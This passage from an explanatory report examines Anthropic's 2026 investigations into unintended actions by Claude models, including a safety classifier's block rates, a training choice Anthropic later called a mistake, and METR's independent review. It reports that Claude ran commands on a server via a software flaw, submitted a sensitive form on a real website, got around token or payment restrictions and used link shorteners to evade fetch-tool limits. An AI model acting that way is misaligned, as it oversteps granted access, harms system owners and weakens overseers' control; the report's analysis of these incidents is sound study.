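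The investigators knew the outcome, but some of the tests were blind to it. The copies that labeled isolated outputs were not shown what happened next, and neither were the other models in the replays. Anthropic also tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which assesses each proposed action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. These figures are only a rough guide, because the classifier looks for dangerous actions rather than unreasonable interpretations and is instructed to allow intended parts of such exercises. But they are consistent with the September view that the Mythos 5 run was bad and that the internal model's case was less clear.

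The harsher verdict on Mythos 5 therefore seems mostly due to new evidence, since it is supported by tests that did not depend on knowing the harm. The case for treating all the incidents alike is weaker. A blinded panel might well have disagreed about Opus 4.7's first visit to the real site or the internal model's belief that it was dealing with a replica.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own training decision

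In the September account, Anthropic also judged one of its own decisions. While training Mythos 5, it produced one version with early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, and a second without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the second version.

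Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". Later experiments support the view that it was a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. But Anthropic didn't have these results when it made the decision. Whether the choice was unreasonable depends on how much weight Anthropic should have given a small decline in alignment scores at the time, and it could have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

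### The October cases

A month later, on October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of incidents. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

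The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of these cases, but noted that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day.

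These models had less excuse in one respect, because a request for payment or a token shows that the owner has restricted access. The cybersecurity prompts, by contrast, contained a false statement that made real systems look like part of the exercise. A limit in a fetching tool is more ambiguous, since it could be a deliberate rule or a technical shortcoming.

Minimal impact does not by itself make a decision less serious. Reading data without paying probably risked little, so a mild verdict would be right even before anyone knew the result. Running commands on somebody else's server could have risked much more, and the lack of damage may have been luck. Anthropic withheld details to protect the organizations involved, so outsiders can't tell how large the risk was in each case. But its response did not depend on serious harm having occurred. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During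 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic has also arranged for METR to investigate all four cybersecurity incidents independently. Under the terms Anthropic described in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

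METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR publications from the autumn could be mistaken for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for that assessment, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

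Similar redactions would make it hard for readers to check a verdict on the cybersecurity incidents. METR's investigators will also know how each run ended, unless they bring in reviewers who have not followed the case. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can at least cut it off where the model committed to a course of action and judge that decision using only what came before.
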